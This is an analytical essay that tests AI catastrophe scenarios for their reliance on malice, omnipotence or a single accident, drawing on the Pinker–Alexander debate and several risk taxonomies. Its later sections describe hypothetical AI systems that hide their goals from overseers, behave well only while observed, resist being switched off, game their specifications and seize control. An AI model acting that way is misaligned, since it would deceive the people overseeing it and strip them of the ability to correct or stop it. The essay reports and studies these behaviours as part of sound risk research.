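# Which AI catastrophe scenarios survive without malice, omnipotence or a single accident

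## What does the familiar doom story assume, and how can a scenario be tested against it?

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction, a permanent loss of human influence over the future, or the global collapse of civilisation. Researchers call a step-by-step account of this kind a threat model. Threat models differ widely in who or what does the damage, how capable the AI must be, and how long the process takes. Critics of the field often describe only one story, in which somebody builds an evil, all-powerful machine that escapes because of one mistake and destroys humanity.

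The familiar doom story assumes malice, omnipotence and a single accident. If every threat model needed all three, a critic could dismiss all the models by refuting any one assumption. A reader can check each scenario to see whether it needs them.

### Who tells the story, and who disputes it

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, set out the story in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), and Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* is his own adaptation of the passage. Pinker grants that people can imagine a doomsday machine that is "malevolent, universally empowered, always on, and tamper-proof", and advises against building one. He later turns to scenarios in which an AI pursues a badly chosen goal too literally, such as a paper-clip maker that turns all reachable matter into paper clips. He writes that this blunder would require people gifted enough to design an omniscient and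 omnipotent AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe "without testing how it works". In the same passage, he argues that intelligence does not bring a will to power and that no mind can solve every problem by thought alone.

The familiar story therefore combines two kinds of story. Pinker compares the older robot stories to Frankenstein, and the paper-clip maker to the genie with three wishes and to King Midas. He knows that the paper-clip maker is not evil, but objects that it has to be all-powerful and its makers have to be careless. Replying that an AI need not be evil does not answer that objection.

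Other critics single out one part of the story. Butterick's essay on AI risk, *Domination*, quotes a US congressman who ruled out "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world", which covers only the malice part. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, addresses omnipotence by criticizing AI companies' fixation on a coming "machine god". Korman thinks the real danger is mundane and gives the example of an OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), argues instead that the AI industry has imposed the story on the public, helped by a long cultural history of tales about intelligent machines.

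The dispute became a public quarrel on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 with an ending in which an AI exterminates humanity. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that formal debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any offence but stood by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous".

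Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He admitted that truth-seeking had never been the point of the challenge; he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. He then addressed four of Pinker's arguments. To the charge that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a magic quantity, he replied that his case requires only that each generation of AI be more intelligent than the last, until at some point AI surpasses humans. Pinker (2026) responded at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. The essay opens with *AI 2027*'s account of the end of the world, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

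Four days later, Pinker discussed the same questions on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), published the same day, is a satirical scorecard written in Rand's voice. Robbins makes a fair observation in it that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban, so they disagree over what kind of thing AI is.

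The mathematician Timothy Gowers has also taken part in this dispute. In early 2025 he argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now describes his earlier objections as "layer-1 arguments", the ones that come to mind first and already have well-known rejoinders. He remains unsure how worried to be.

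Two complaints from sceptics show why it makes sense to examine scenarios one at a time. In a comment reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker objected that people who fear AI lay out a chain of abstract reasoning while "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for the AI company Mechanize in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), had nearly the opposite complaint. They wanted to engage with their critics but found "no standard argument to respond to". Both complaints are reasonable, and both can be addressed by writing out each scenario's chain of reasoning separately and examining its steps.

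### How strong is each assumption?

"Malice", "omnipotence" and "accident" can each mean several things, so a scenario that does not assume the strongest meaning of a word may still assume a weaker one.

Scenarios can be sorted into three levels of malice. The strongest is *ill will*, a wish to harm people for its own sake, like that of the vengeful robot in films. The next is *harmful intent*, which means knowingly choosing to harm people as a means to something else. A burglar who shoots a guard need not hate the guard. The AI in the *AI 2027* ending belongs at this level because, as Pinker retells it, it covers prairies and icecaps with factories and kills the remaining humans once it finds them an impediment. The lowest level is *neither*, which covers harm that nobody aims at, including harm that somebody foresees and disregards. The border between harmful intent and disregard is thin,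 and scenario authors do not always say which they mean.

The malice may also belong to a person. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort scenarios in which all or almost all humans die by whether an intent to kill led to the deaths and, if so, whether a state, an institution, an individual or an AI held it. They apply the legal doctrine of transferred intent, so if somebody sets out to kill a few people and nearly everyone dies as a result, they count the whole event as intentional. Removing malice from a scenario therefore means removing it from the people as well as the machines.

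Power has four levels:

- *Omnipotence* is the power to achieve any goal in the physical world, with no serious limit from resources, time, experiment or opposition.
- *Superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
- *Human-expert level in great numbers* means very many copies of a system, each about as able as a skilled professional.
- *Limited systems with authority* are AIs with patchy or narrow abilities that people have put in charge of something important.

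Superintelligence is easy to confuse with omnipotence. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a widespread view among AI researchers and their circle that AI will soon be far better than the most capable people at almost every kind of thinking. That is a very strong claim about thinking, but it leaves open how much such a system could do while it still needed electricity, materials and time.

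At the lower end of the scale, intelligence and power come apart in the other direction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express what they call effective power as

power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for cognitive capability, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority that people delegate to the system, k for its coordination and coupling with other systems, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. Nobody can calculate anything with this, as the two authors say themselves: F has no known form, and a larger value of one factor does not always mean more danger. What the formula does is list the places where power can come from. A mediocre system that approves every payment in a banking network has a low c and a high d, and its errors could do more damage than those of a brilliant system that only answers questions.

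The third assumption concerns what triggers the catastrophe. A *single accident* is one unplanned failure without which the catastrophe would not have happened. A slightly weaker assumption is *one decisive event*, planned or not, such as a coup or the deliberate release of a weapon. An even weaker one is *repeated or common-cause failures*. Failures have a common cause when many systems or safeguards fail together because they share a flaw. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems built on the same models, data or instructions can make correlated errors without anyone directing them. Finally, there may be *no event at all*, only a long transfer of decisions from people to machines.

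A catastrophe is due to a single accident only if it would not have happened without that accident. Suppose a forest burns after months of drought. Investigators may be able to trace the fire to a match dropped by a hiker, but if a hundred other sparks would have done the same that summer, the forest did not burn because of one accident. Similarly, some AI scenarios open with a vivid mishap, though another would have led to the same catastrophe.

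### The test

To test a scenario, one writes it as a chain of steps, each of which is supposed to follow from the earlier ones. One then removes a single assumption wherever it occurs and checks whether every step still follows.

Sienicki and Sienicki supply a general pattern for the chain. A hazardous process involving AI has effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows, recovery fails, and the outcome becomes permanent. They insist that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole. The method works equally well on critics' arguments. *Why They Disagree* (2025) already breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of this sort, including the objection that an AI brilliant enough to cure cancer could hardly fail to see that the goal excludes killing everyone. That objection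 includes a premise about misunderstanding, so it applies to scenarios in which the AI misunderstands its goal.

There are three possible verdicts. The scenario *falls* if some step no longer follows without the assumption and no weaker assumption can repair it. It *survives with a weaker assumption* if one can repair the step. For example, the author may have written as though the machine could do anything when superintelligence would be enough. The scenario *never needed the assumption* if every step still follows without it. A scenario that gets the second verdict usually needs further defence, because the weaker assumption may itself be hard to believe.

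A short scenario might begin with a company that owns a great deal of land telling an AI system to maximise the company's profit.

1. The company gives the system authority to buy, sell and build.
2. The system finds that farmland earns more under solar panels and machinery than under crops, and converts it.
3. The managers see the profits and leave it running.
4. Competing companies install similar systems, which do the same.
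5. Food becomes too scarce for most people.
6. Governments fail to reverse the change.

The scenario still works without ill will. The system converts farmland because of the prices of electricity and wheat, and no step depends on a feeling about people.

It is harder to tell whether the scenario depends on harmful intent. The farmland step comes from a longer scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, who class it as unintentional because no one in it has the goal of killing humans. Yet in their version some people protest violently to regain control, and machines kill them "as pests". That is harmful intent on a small scale, and it helps to explain why resistance fails. Without the killing, the story could still explain why people cannot get the land back, because by that stage in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario humans are a minority of voters as well as of consumers. The scenario can therefore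 do without the killing, provided that people have already lost most of their political power.

The scenario survives without omnipotence. An AI would need enormous power to defeat its own managers, the courts and the army, but it does not have to defeat managers who are pleased with its results. A limited system is therefore enough if people give it broad authority. The scenario must instead assume that boards and governments will keep delegating while food runs short, which is a claim about how people behave.

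The six steps above also have a gap unrelated to the machine's intelligence. They leave out an earlier step in which most people lose their incomes, and without it the food shortage does not follow. When food becomes scarce its price rises, and at some price farming pays better than solar panels again, so the shortage lasts only if hungry people have no money to bid with. In Critch and Tsimerman's account, robots have become the main producers and consumers by the time food runs short, so human demand hardly moves the market.

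Now suppose that only one company gave the instruction to maximise profit, and did so by mistake. The other companies would keep farming, food would become somewhat more expensive, and there would be no catastrophe. The scenario therefore doesn't depend on a single accident, because it becomes dangerous only when many companies make the same choice, and the shortage would then happen even if any one of them had chosen differently.

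### Which ending?

Whether a scenario survives can depend on how it is supposed to end, and Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the possible endings strictly. *Extinction* means that no living human remains. A disaster that killed billions would not qualify. Because people live in scattered places and vary widely in how much they depend on modern infrastructure, an argument for extinction must account for the last survivors. *Permanent disempowerment* means that humanity loses meaningful influence over its own future and has no realistic way to regain it, though people might remain numerous and even prosperous. A *global collapse* destroys the institutions and industries that sustain civilisation, and survivors may or may not be able to rebuild. After a *recoverable disaster*, survivors can rebuild and still govern themselves, however terrible the losses.

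The farmland scenario requires much less to end in disempowerment than in extinction. For extinction, something would have to kill even subsistence farmers, people in fishing villages and anyone who grows their own vegetables. Critch and Tsimerman add one possible cause, pollution that is toxic to humans but harmless to machines. For disempowerment, the economy would only have to stop running for human customers, with no institution able to reverse the change.

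Surveys tend not to separate extinction from disempowerment. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The responses don't show how much of that probability was for extinction and how much was for disempowerment.

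A little probability theory keeps disasters apart from permanent endings. Let C be a civilisation-scale disaster that AI helps to cause, and let E be any of the permanent endings: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Let Q be the chance that humanity avoids all of those endings if the disaster happens. Then, following Sienicki and Sienicki,

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

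With invented numbers, a 10% chance of disaster and a 10% chance that a disaster leads to a permanent ending give 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. A convincing argument for a 10% chance of disaster doesn't establish the 1%, which also depends on why recovery would fail. The last term covers permanent endings without a prior disaster, such as a slow loss of influence. Leaving it out means assuming that their probability is zero.

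The test shows what a scenario's conclusion depends on, not how probable the scenario is. A scenario can require no malice, omnipotence or accident and still include a step that nobody should believe. The farmland scenario may be one of these, because it requires governments to be so passive. A scenario that fails the test because it depends on malice is still a danger if someone malicious has a capable AI.

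## Which published scenarios are there to test?

Researchers have classified the dangers of AI many times, and their categories show which assumptions they thought important. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) gathered existing classifications into a database, whose March 2026 version held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They tagged about 35% of the entries as intentional harm and 35% as unintentional harm. The intent was unclear in the rest.

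Those figures suggest that writers on AI risk do not rely heavily on malice, but they are weak evidence about catastrophes. Many entries concern ordinary harms such as discrimination and leaked data. The "intentional" tag also covers more than malice. Slattery and colleagues apply it to any harm that was an expected result of pursuing a goal, including harm that somebody foresaw and disregarded. Writers also disagree about intent within a single kind of risk. Of the entries on AI concentrating power in few hands, 35% present it as intentional and 33% as unintentional.

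### Sorting by technical cause

*Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, November 2022), by eight members of DeepMind's safety team, surveys ten threat models. It covers only misaligned AI, not human misuse, and classifies each threat model by its technical cause and its path to catastrophe.

They used two technical causes. *Specification gaming* happens when a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. A system rewarded for keeping a room at a set temperature might learn to tamper with the thermometer. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the scoring is sound, but the system learns the wrong goal from it. If the coin in a video game always lies at the right-hand edge during training, a system may learn to run right instead of to find coins, and nobody will notice until somebody moves the coin.

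There are also two paths. In *misaligned power-seeking*, a system with an unintended goal gathers power because power helps it reach the goal, and people lose their own power. In the *interaction of multiple systems*, the harm comes from what many systems do together.

Eight of the ten models involve power-seeking. They include Joseph Carlsmith's general argument that capable, planning systems will tend to seek power, Ajeya Cotra's account of a model that behaves well only while people are in control, and Nate Soares's warning that a leap in ability could leave every safety method inadequate. Only two models describe a catastrophe that arises through interaction. One is Andrew Critch's story of automated companies competing until people cannot survive. The other is the first of two stories by Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue easily measured targets until human values no longer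 steer society.

Christiano's later comments suggested that the AI systems in his story did seek power. Kenton and colleagues analysed the story without power-seeking, partly because that made it most different from the other models. They then found it less believable, since without an adversary people might simply keep correcting the targets, and this version needs a reason why they wouldn't.

The companion post *Clarifying AI X-risk*, by the same eight authors, describes a threat model that all of them found plausible. In this model, developers reach human-level general AI by scaling up existing deep-learning methods and tuning the results with human feedback, with few fundamentally new ideas. Through a mixture of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, training produces a system that plans towards a goal nobody intended. The system seeks power and hides its aims from its overseers,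 who fail to catch the deception partly because they can't read its inner workings well enough. Society also responds inadequately to warning shots, which are serious but survivable incidents. The authors judged Cotra's model the closest to their own.

This consensus model doesn't require ill will, though the system deceives people deliberately, which makes harmful intent harder to rule out. It doesn't depend on a single accident either. A flaw in a standard training method may affect many systems, and the catastrophe also requires people to mishandle the warnings.

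### Sorting by who means harm

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper, covers more than misaligned AI. It distinguishes four areas of risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In *misuse*, a user tells the system to do harm. In *misalignment*, the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. *Mistakes* are harms that the AI did not know it would cause. *Structural risks* arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm.

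The definition of structural risk is very close to the test for a single accident. A catastrophe is not structural if correcting a single person or system would have averted it.

The misaligned AI that Shah and colleagues describe may wish people well, even though a diagram in their paper labels it "an adversary". They use "knowingly" very loosely, to include a system with an instinctive bias picked up in training, and even one that training has taught to believe honestly that a harmful action is good.

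Of the risk areas in the DeepMind paper, mistakes come closest to the scenario of a machine let loose by a blunder, and the paper partly agrees with the sceptics about it. It says severe harm from AI mistakes should be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other standard engineering practices work well when there is no adversary. It therefore leaves mistakes out. It also leaves out structural risks, because a developer can do little about them alone.

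Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy depends on intent more than any other scheme here. Gowers originally planned to build his post on extinction risk around it. Jacob Tsimerman, its second author, announced in 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Sorting by who, if anyone, meant to kill gives five classes of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman tell a story for each:

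- *Unintentional omnicide*: the farmland scenario, in its original longer form.
- *Omnicide by states*: drone fleets enforce pre-programmed red lines, and small clashes grow into a global war.
- *Omnicide by institutions*: robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases lethal pathogens.
- *Omnicide by individuals*: terrorists rehearse an attack on humanity in simulated worlds, then carry it out.
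- *Omnicide by AI*: a social media AI obtains a more general system, the two take control, and the machines later exterminate the survivors.

Every omnicide fits at least one class. When a case fits several, Critch and Tsimerman can assign it to the first that applies, in the order above. A war that states began and AI systems finished would then count as omnicide by states, so the label can leave out much of what the AI did.

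The classes differ in who intended to kill somebody, which is a much weaker intent than a wish to destroy humanity. The governments in the drone story want to defend their borders. The machines in the AI story harvest people and the rest of the living world for fuel and building material, so they intend harm without any hatred. Only the terrorists clearly show ill will in the strict sense, some of whom want to punish humanity for past genocides or enjoy the thought of power over everyone.

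*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale risks by whose actions cause them, whether those actors are unified and whether they act deliberately. One of its six types is wilful indifference, which includes a company selling a product it knows will kill people. Under the 2025 taxonomy's simple division into intended and unintended deaths, those deaths would probably count as unintentional, alongside deaths that nobody foresaw.

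### Sorting on seven dimensions

Both malice and the single accident come into a scheme by Ze Shen Chin, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, rates six commonly discussed risks on seven dimensions:

- *Intent* separates misuse from accident.
- *Competency* records whether the AI does harm by succeeding at something or by failing.
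- *Entity* is whoever causes the harm: humans, AI or both.
- *Polarity* separates the acts of one agent from interactions among several.
- *Linearity* separates a direct chain of causes from feedback loops and cascades.
- *Reach* is internalised if the harm stays mostly with those involved in the activity, and externalised if it spills over to others.
- *Order* separates direct effects from the later effects of those effects.

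"Variable" marks a dimension that is not specific to the risk. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Cyber offence | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
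| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalised | First |
| Environmental risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

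Only the CBRN and cyber risks are intentional, while gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk are unintentional. Sudden loss of control, which most resembles the familiar doom story, can be either, because in Chin's view the AI has to be competent enough to carry out its plans but need not intend the result.

A "linear" risk doesn't have to start with a single accident. Environmental risk is linear but has no triggering event, since emissions from data centres build up over time. A CBRN attack is linear and has a clear triggering event, but that event is deliberate. For geopolitical risk, Chin writes that the catastrophe "could be triggered by any event" once an AI race has made relations between countries tense enough, so the particular trigger matters little.

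Some of the ratings are doubtful. The table follows Chin's summary, but the paper's discussion of gradual loss of control rates competency and order as "variable". Counting the harm from a biological weapon as internalised also seems questionable, since a pandemic would mostly kill people who had no part in making the weapon. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and assigns no probabilities or severities.

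### What the schemes leave out

None of these schemes sorts scenarios by how powerful the AI has to be. Chin's competency dimension counts both a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen and a superintelligence that builds its own drones as competent. In the DeepMind review, Carlsmith's and Soares's threat models both lead to misaligned power-seeking. Carlsmith requires systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, such as research or military strategy, while Soares imagines a system that "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world". A sceptic could reasonably accept Carlsmith's scenario but reject Soares's because it requires a more powerful AI.

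The 2025 DeepMind paper specifies a level of ability only to define its scope. Shah and colleagues consider AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. Sienicki and Sienicki list where an AI's power can come from, but don't say how much ability each pathway would take. Readers therefore can't tell from a taxonomy whether a scenario requires an omnipotent AI.

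Catastrophes without a clear beginning also get less attention than they should. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) presents a library of crises, covering power concentration, loss of control, and biological and cyber threats, to help governments work out what powers they would need. Where possible, it uses scenarios with clear trigger events, because those make it easier to say when a crisis starts and where to intervene. That is sensible for emergency planners, but anyone who learned about AI risk from such a library would overestimate how much catastrophes depend on decisive events. Harm from interactions among AI systems is also easy to miss. Slattery and colleagues found it mentioned in only 7% of the documents they reviewed.

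The labels are also a poor guide to the capabilities a government would need in a crisis. When Mengesha and colleagues compared these needs across scenarios, those within one class varied about as much as those from different classes. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities in this pilot, each at most twice. Still, the result is a reason to test particular scenarios instead of broad classes such as "loss of control".

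### The scenarios to be tested

Nine scenarios cover most of what these researchers describe. They can overlap or lead into one another. Chin, for instance, imagines an AI race that ends with an authoritarian regime using AI to attack an autonomous weapons system.

- *Takeover by one superintelligence*: a single superintelligent AI gains control that people cannot take back.
- *Takeover by many AIs*: large numbers of AI systems gain that control together, though no one of them could do it alone.
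- *Mass-casualty misuse*: people use an AI that follows their instructions to kill on a huge scale, for example with an engineered disease.
- *AI-assisted coup*: a small group seizes a state by using AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose help it would otherwise need.
- *Gradual disempowerment*: people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.
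- *Runaway competition between automated firms*: companies run by AI compete to produce more until they use up or destroy what people need to live.
- *Accumulated crises*: many smaller AI-related disruptions weaken society until it can no longer absorb the next one.
- *Cascading failure of automated systems*: a fault spreads through systems that depend on one another faster than people can contain it.
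- *War between states*: AI heightens tension between countries or speeds up escalation, and the resulting war destroys civilisation or kills nearly everyone.

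## Would an AI have to hate people to harm them?

Sienicki and Sienicki think that dangerous behaviour doesn't imply a malevolent intention. This seems hardest to accept for the two takeover scenarios, in which AI systems deceive their overseers, gather power and keep it, because people who behave like that are usually ambitious, resentful or cruel. Sienicki and Sienicki consider "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question, and would ask instead what objective a system pursues, which actions are open to it, how reliably people can evaluate it and whether anyone can still intervene.

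Even the most pessimistic researchers make their case without assuming that an AI would hate people. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that those goals will very probably be wrong, and that building it would therefore be lethally dangerous.

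The goals needn't involve feelings either, which weakens Gowers's former objection about wants. In this limited sense, a system has a goal if it chooses actions according to how well they bring about some outcome. A chess program will give up its queen to force checkmate, and its opponent can predict the move without deciding whether the program feels any desire to win.

### How training can produce goals that nobody intended

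Developers do not write a modern AI system's goals into its code. They train a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, until it performs well. *Threat Model Literature Review* includes a toy version of this process by Rohin Shah of DeepMind:

1. Start with a network whose numbers are random.
2. Change the numbers slightly, also at random.
3. Keep the change if the network now does better at the training task.
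4. Repeat an enormous number of times.

Real training is far more efficient, but Shah expects it to produce systems with similar safety properties. Step 3 compares only performance, so it cannot distinguish a network with the intended goal from one whose goal merely coincided with high scores. This allows goal misgeneralisation, as in the video game with the coin.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, describes how this could go wrong as systems become more capable. In Ngo's account, which the same review summarises, a network gradually learns to represent possible outcomes and to plan towards those that training has reinforced. Because rewards match human preferences imperfectly, developers sometimes reinforce the wrong thing. A model trained to make money might manipulate a market illegally, and one trained to win people's approval might play down its mistakes.

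The goals most likely to carry over into new situations are those that led to reward in many kinds of task. These may include honesty and obedience, as the developers hope, but also all-purpose cheats and strategies, such as sounding persuasive or gaining information, resources and power. Developers can train away the bad goals they notice, but noticing them becomes harder once a model has *situational awareness*, an understanding that it is an AI in training and that people are judging its behaviour. A model with a bad goal can then behave well under observation, and the developers will reward it for doing so.

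Ajeya Cotra works through a case in which a company trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks with human feedback. While people are in control, Alex best achieves its goal by pleasing them. Later, as many copies of Alex run much of the world's research and human control weakens, seizing power becomes a better way to achieve the same goal. Cotra doesn't need to know what the goal is, because control would let Alex direct its own time and resources permanently, whether the goal is high reward or something else that training happened to instil. The story depends on the assumptions that companies race ahead, that this training method is enough to produce very powerful systems, and that developers take only the most obvious precautions.

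An unintended goal isn't necessarily a terrible one. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares learning human values to learning human faces. An image generator trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose. Human values also vary from person to person, so an AI whose values differed slightly from its developers' might be no worse than another human. Grace makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be almost anything. The danger therefore comes more from concealment than from small errors in learning, and concealment is also the part of the process that researchers find hardest to observe.

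### Why power helps with most goals

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that power and resources help with most goals, so systems with very different goals may seek them. At its core is a simple result about choice. Let A be the set of options open to an agent, and let u(x) be the value of option x by the agent's own standard. The best it can achieve is

V(A) = max u(x), over all x in A.

If we add options to A to make a larger set B, then V(B) ≥ V(A), because the agent can still choose whatever was best before. This holds whether u measures cured patients, stamps or anything else. Money, computing time and continued operation all give an agent more options, so an agent with almost any goal has some reason to get them if it gives up nothing to do so.

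Gaining new options usually has drawbacks. Gathering resources takes time, and Grace points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time earning money to invest in playing better. Power is much more attractive to an agent with long-term goals than to one with short-term goals. An AI that acquired the means to resist being switched off might also alarm its owners into switching it off at once, leaving it worse off than if it had never had the extra option. The inequality also allows V(B) to equal V(A), in which case the new options add no value.

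Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved something stronger about how often the extra options are worth having. They studied a simplified world, a *Markov decision process*, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent collects a reward and chooses an action, which affects the state it enters next. They defined the power of a state s as

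POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward in s, which the agent gets whatever it does next. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. A state has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

A small example illustrates the proof. A robot can let its owner switch it off, which leaves it in state X for good, or it can stay on and then settle in either state Y or state Z. Suppose the three states carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the largest reward is in Y or Z, so a robot that cares enough about the long run will stay on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that if one action leads to a set of possibilities that includes a copy of everything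 another action leads to, shuffling the rewards among the states will favour the first action at least as often as the second.

The proof contains no rivals, people or emotions, so the tendency it describes cannot depend on ill will. But its assumptions are strict. The agent must always know exactly which state it is in and act optimally, and the world must have the right symmetry. "Most goals" means most ways of shuffling the rewards, each counted equally, but developers do not choose rewards that way. If the robot's owner deliberately puts the largest reward in state X, an optimal robot will let itself be switched off.

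### Carlsmith's argument without hostility

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argued from informal premises about the systems that companies are likely to build. The paper concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some important tasks, make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and understand how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith's main hypothesis is that if such a system plans in pursuit of a goal its developers didn't intend, it should be expected by default to seek power they didn't intend either, because power widens its options.

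As *Threat Model Literature Review* sets it out, the full argument has six claims, most of them conditional on the earlier ones:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
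5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each claim, and multiplying them gave about 5% by 2070. None of the claims mentions hatred, resentment or cruelty, so the argument doesn't depend on ill will. The eight DeepMind reviewers thought its weak point was that Carlsmith says little about whether such systems would seek power by default, or about how anyone would come to develop them. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat the argument as conditional. They write that control over resources might help a system reach some other objective, but this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

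### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Pinker's best-known objection is about motive. In *Enlightenment Now* he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Humans combine intelligence with a desire for dominance because natural selection is competitive, and ancestors who beat their rivals left more descendants. Engineers design AI systems rather than breeding them through that kind of competition, so Pinker sees no reason to expect intelligent AI to desire dominance too.

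Most of Pinker's opponents share his premise that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularise the paper-clip maker, calls the general idea the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion from it, because it also means that intelligence doesn't bring kindness. Pinker's objection therefore works well against a machine that seeks power for its own sake, but not against one that gathers power to do some other job.

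Alexander gave a reply of this kind well before the current dispute. In his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a machine whose only goal is to cure cancer considers launching nuclear missiles, because a world without people has no cancer. It has no urge to dominate anyone. Sceptics answer that a machine clever enough to do this would know that nobody meant it to. It probably would, but it could know what people meant without having that as its goal. The AI in *AI 2027* likewise kills people because they are in its way, and by then, as Pinker notes, it has cured most diseases and ended poverty.

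Alexander's October argument about successive generations of AI concerns ability instead. In support, Alexander says that AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. This is a reasonable case for expecting AI to become much more capable. It can't show that a more capable system will use its abilities against people because, as Pinker himself says, ability and motive are separate.

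Philosophers have raised a more difficult objection, that power may not be as generally useful as it sounds. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) asked what a perfectly rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires and keep more options open for later. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving oneself or even surviving, all of which Bostrom had expected. He concluded that the argument at best weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe.

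Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, is somewhat more favourable to the claim. Tarsney thinks it contains some truth but may predict little, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A fortune is more useful than a good reputation for some purposes and less useful for others. The claim is more informative about an agent with a real chance of near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any purpose. Instrumental convergence is therefore most persuasive when the AI is already very powerful, and anyone who doubts that an AI could come close to omnipotence has some reason to doubt that it would seek power.

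Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, goes further and proposes dropping the concept. Arepo argues that its definition has always been murky and that sweeping predictions of this type, made before there is any evidence, have a poor record. Grace suggests that an AI might instead behave like a thermostat, which pushes a room towards 20 degrees without seeking out every possible way of getting there. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might plan, forecast and bargain like someone trying to make the chain profitable, and never consider taking over a government to do it. Employers tend to prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who will do anything for the company, so the market may also favour AI systems that follow the rules.

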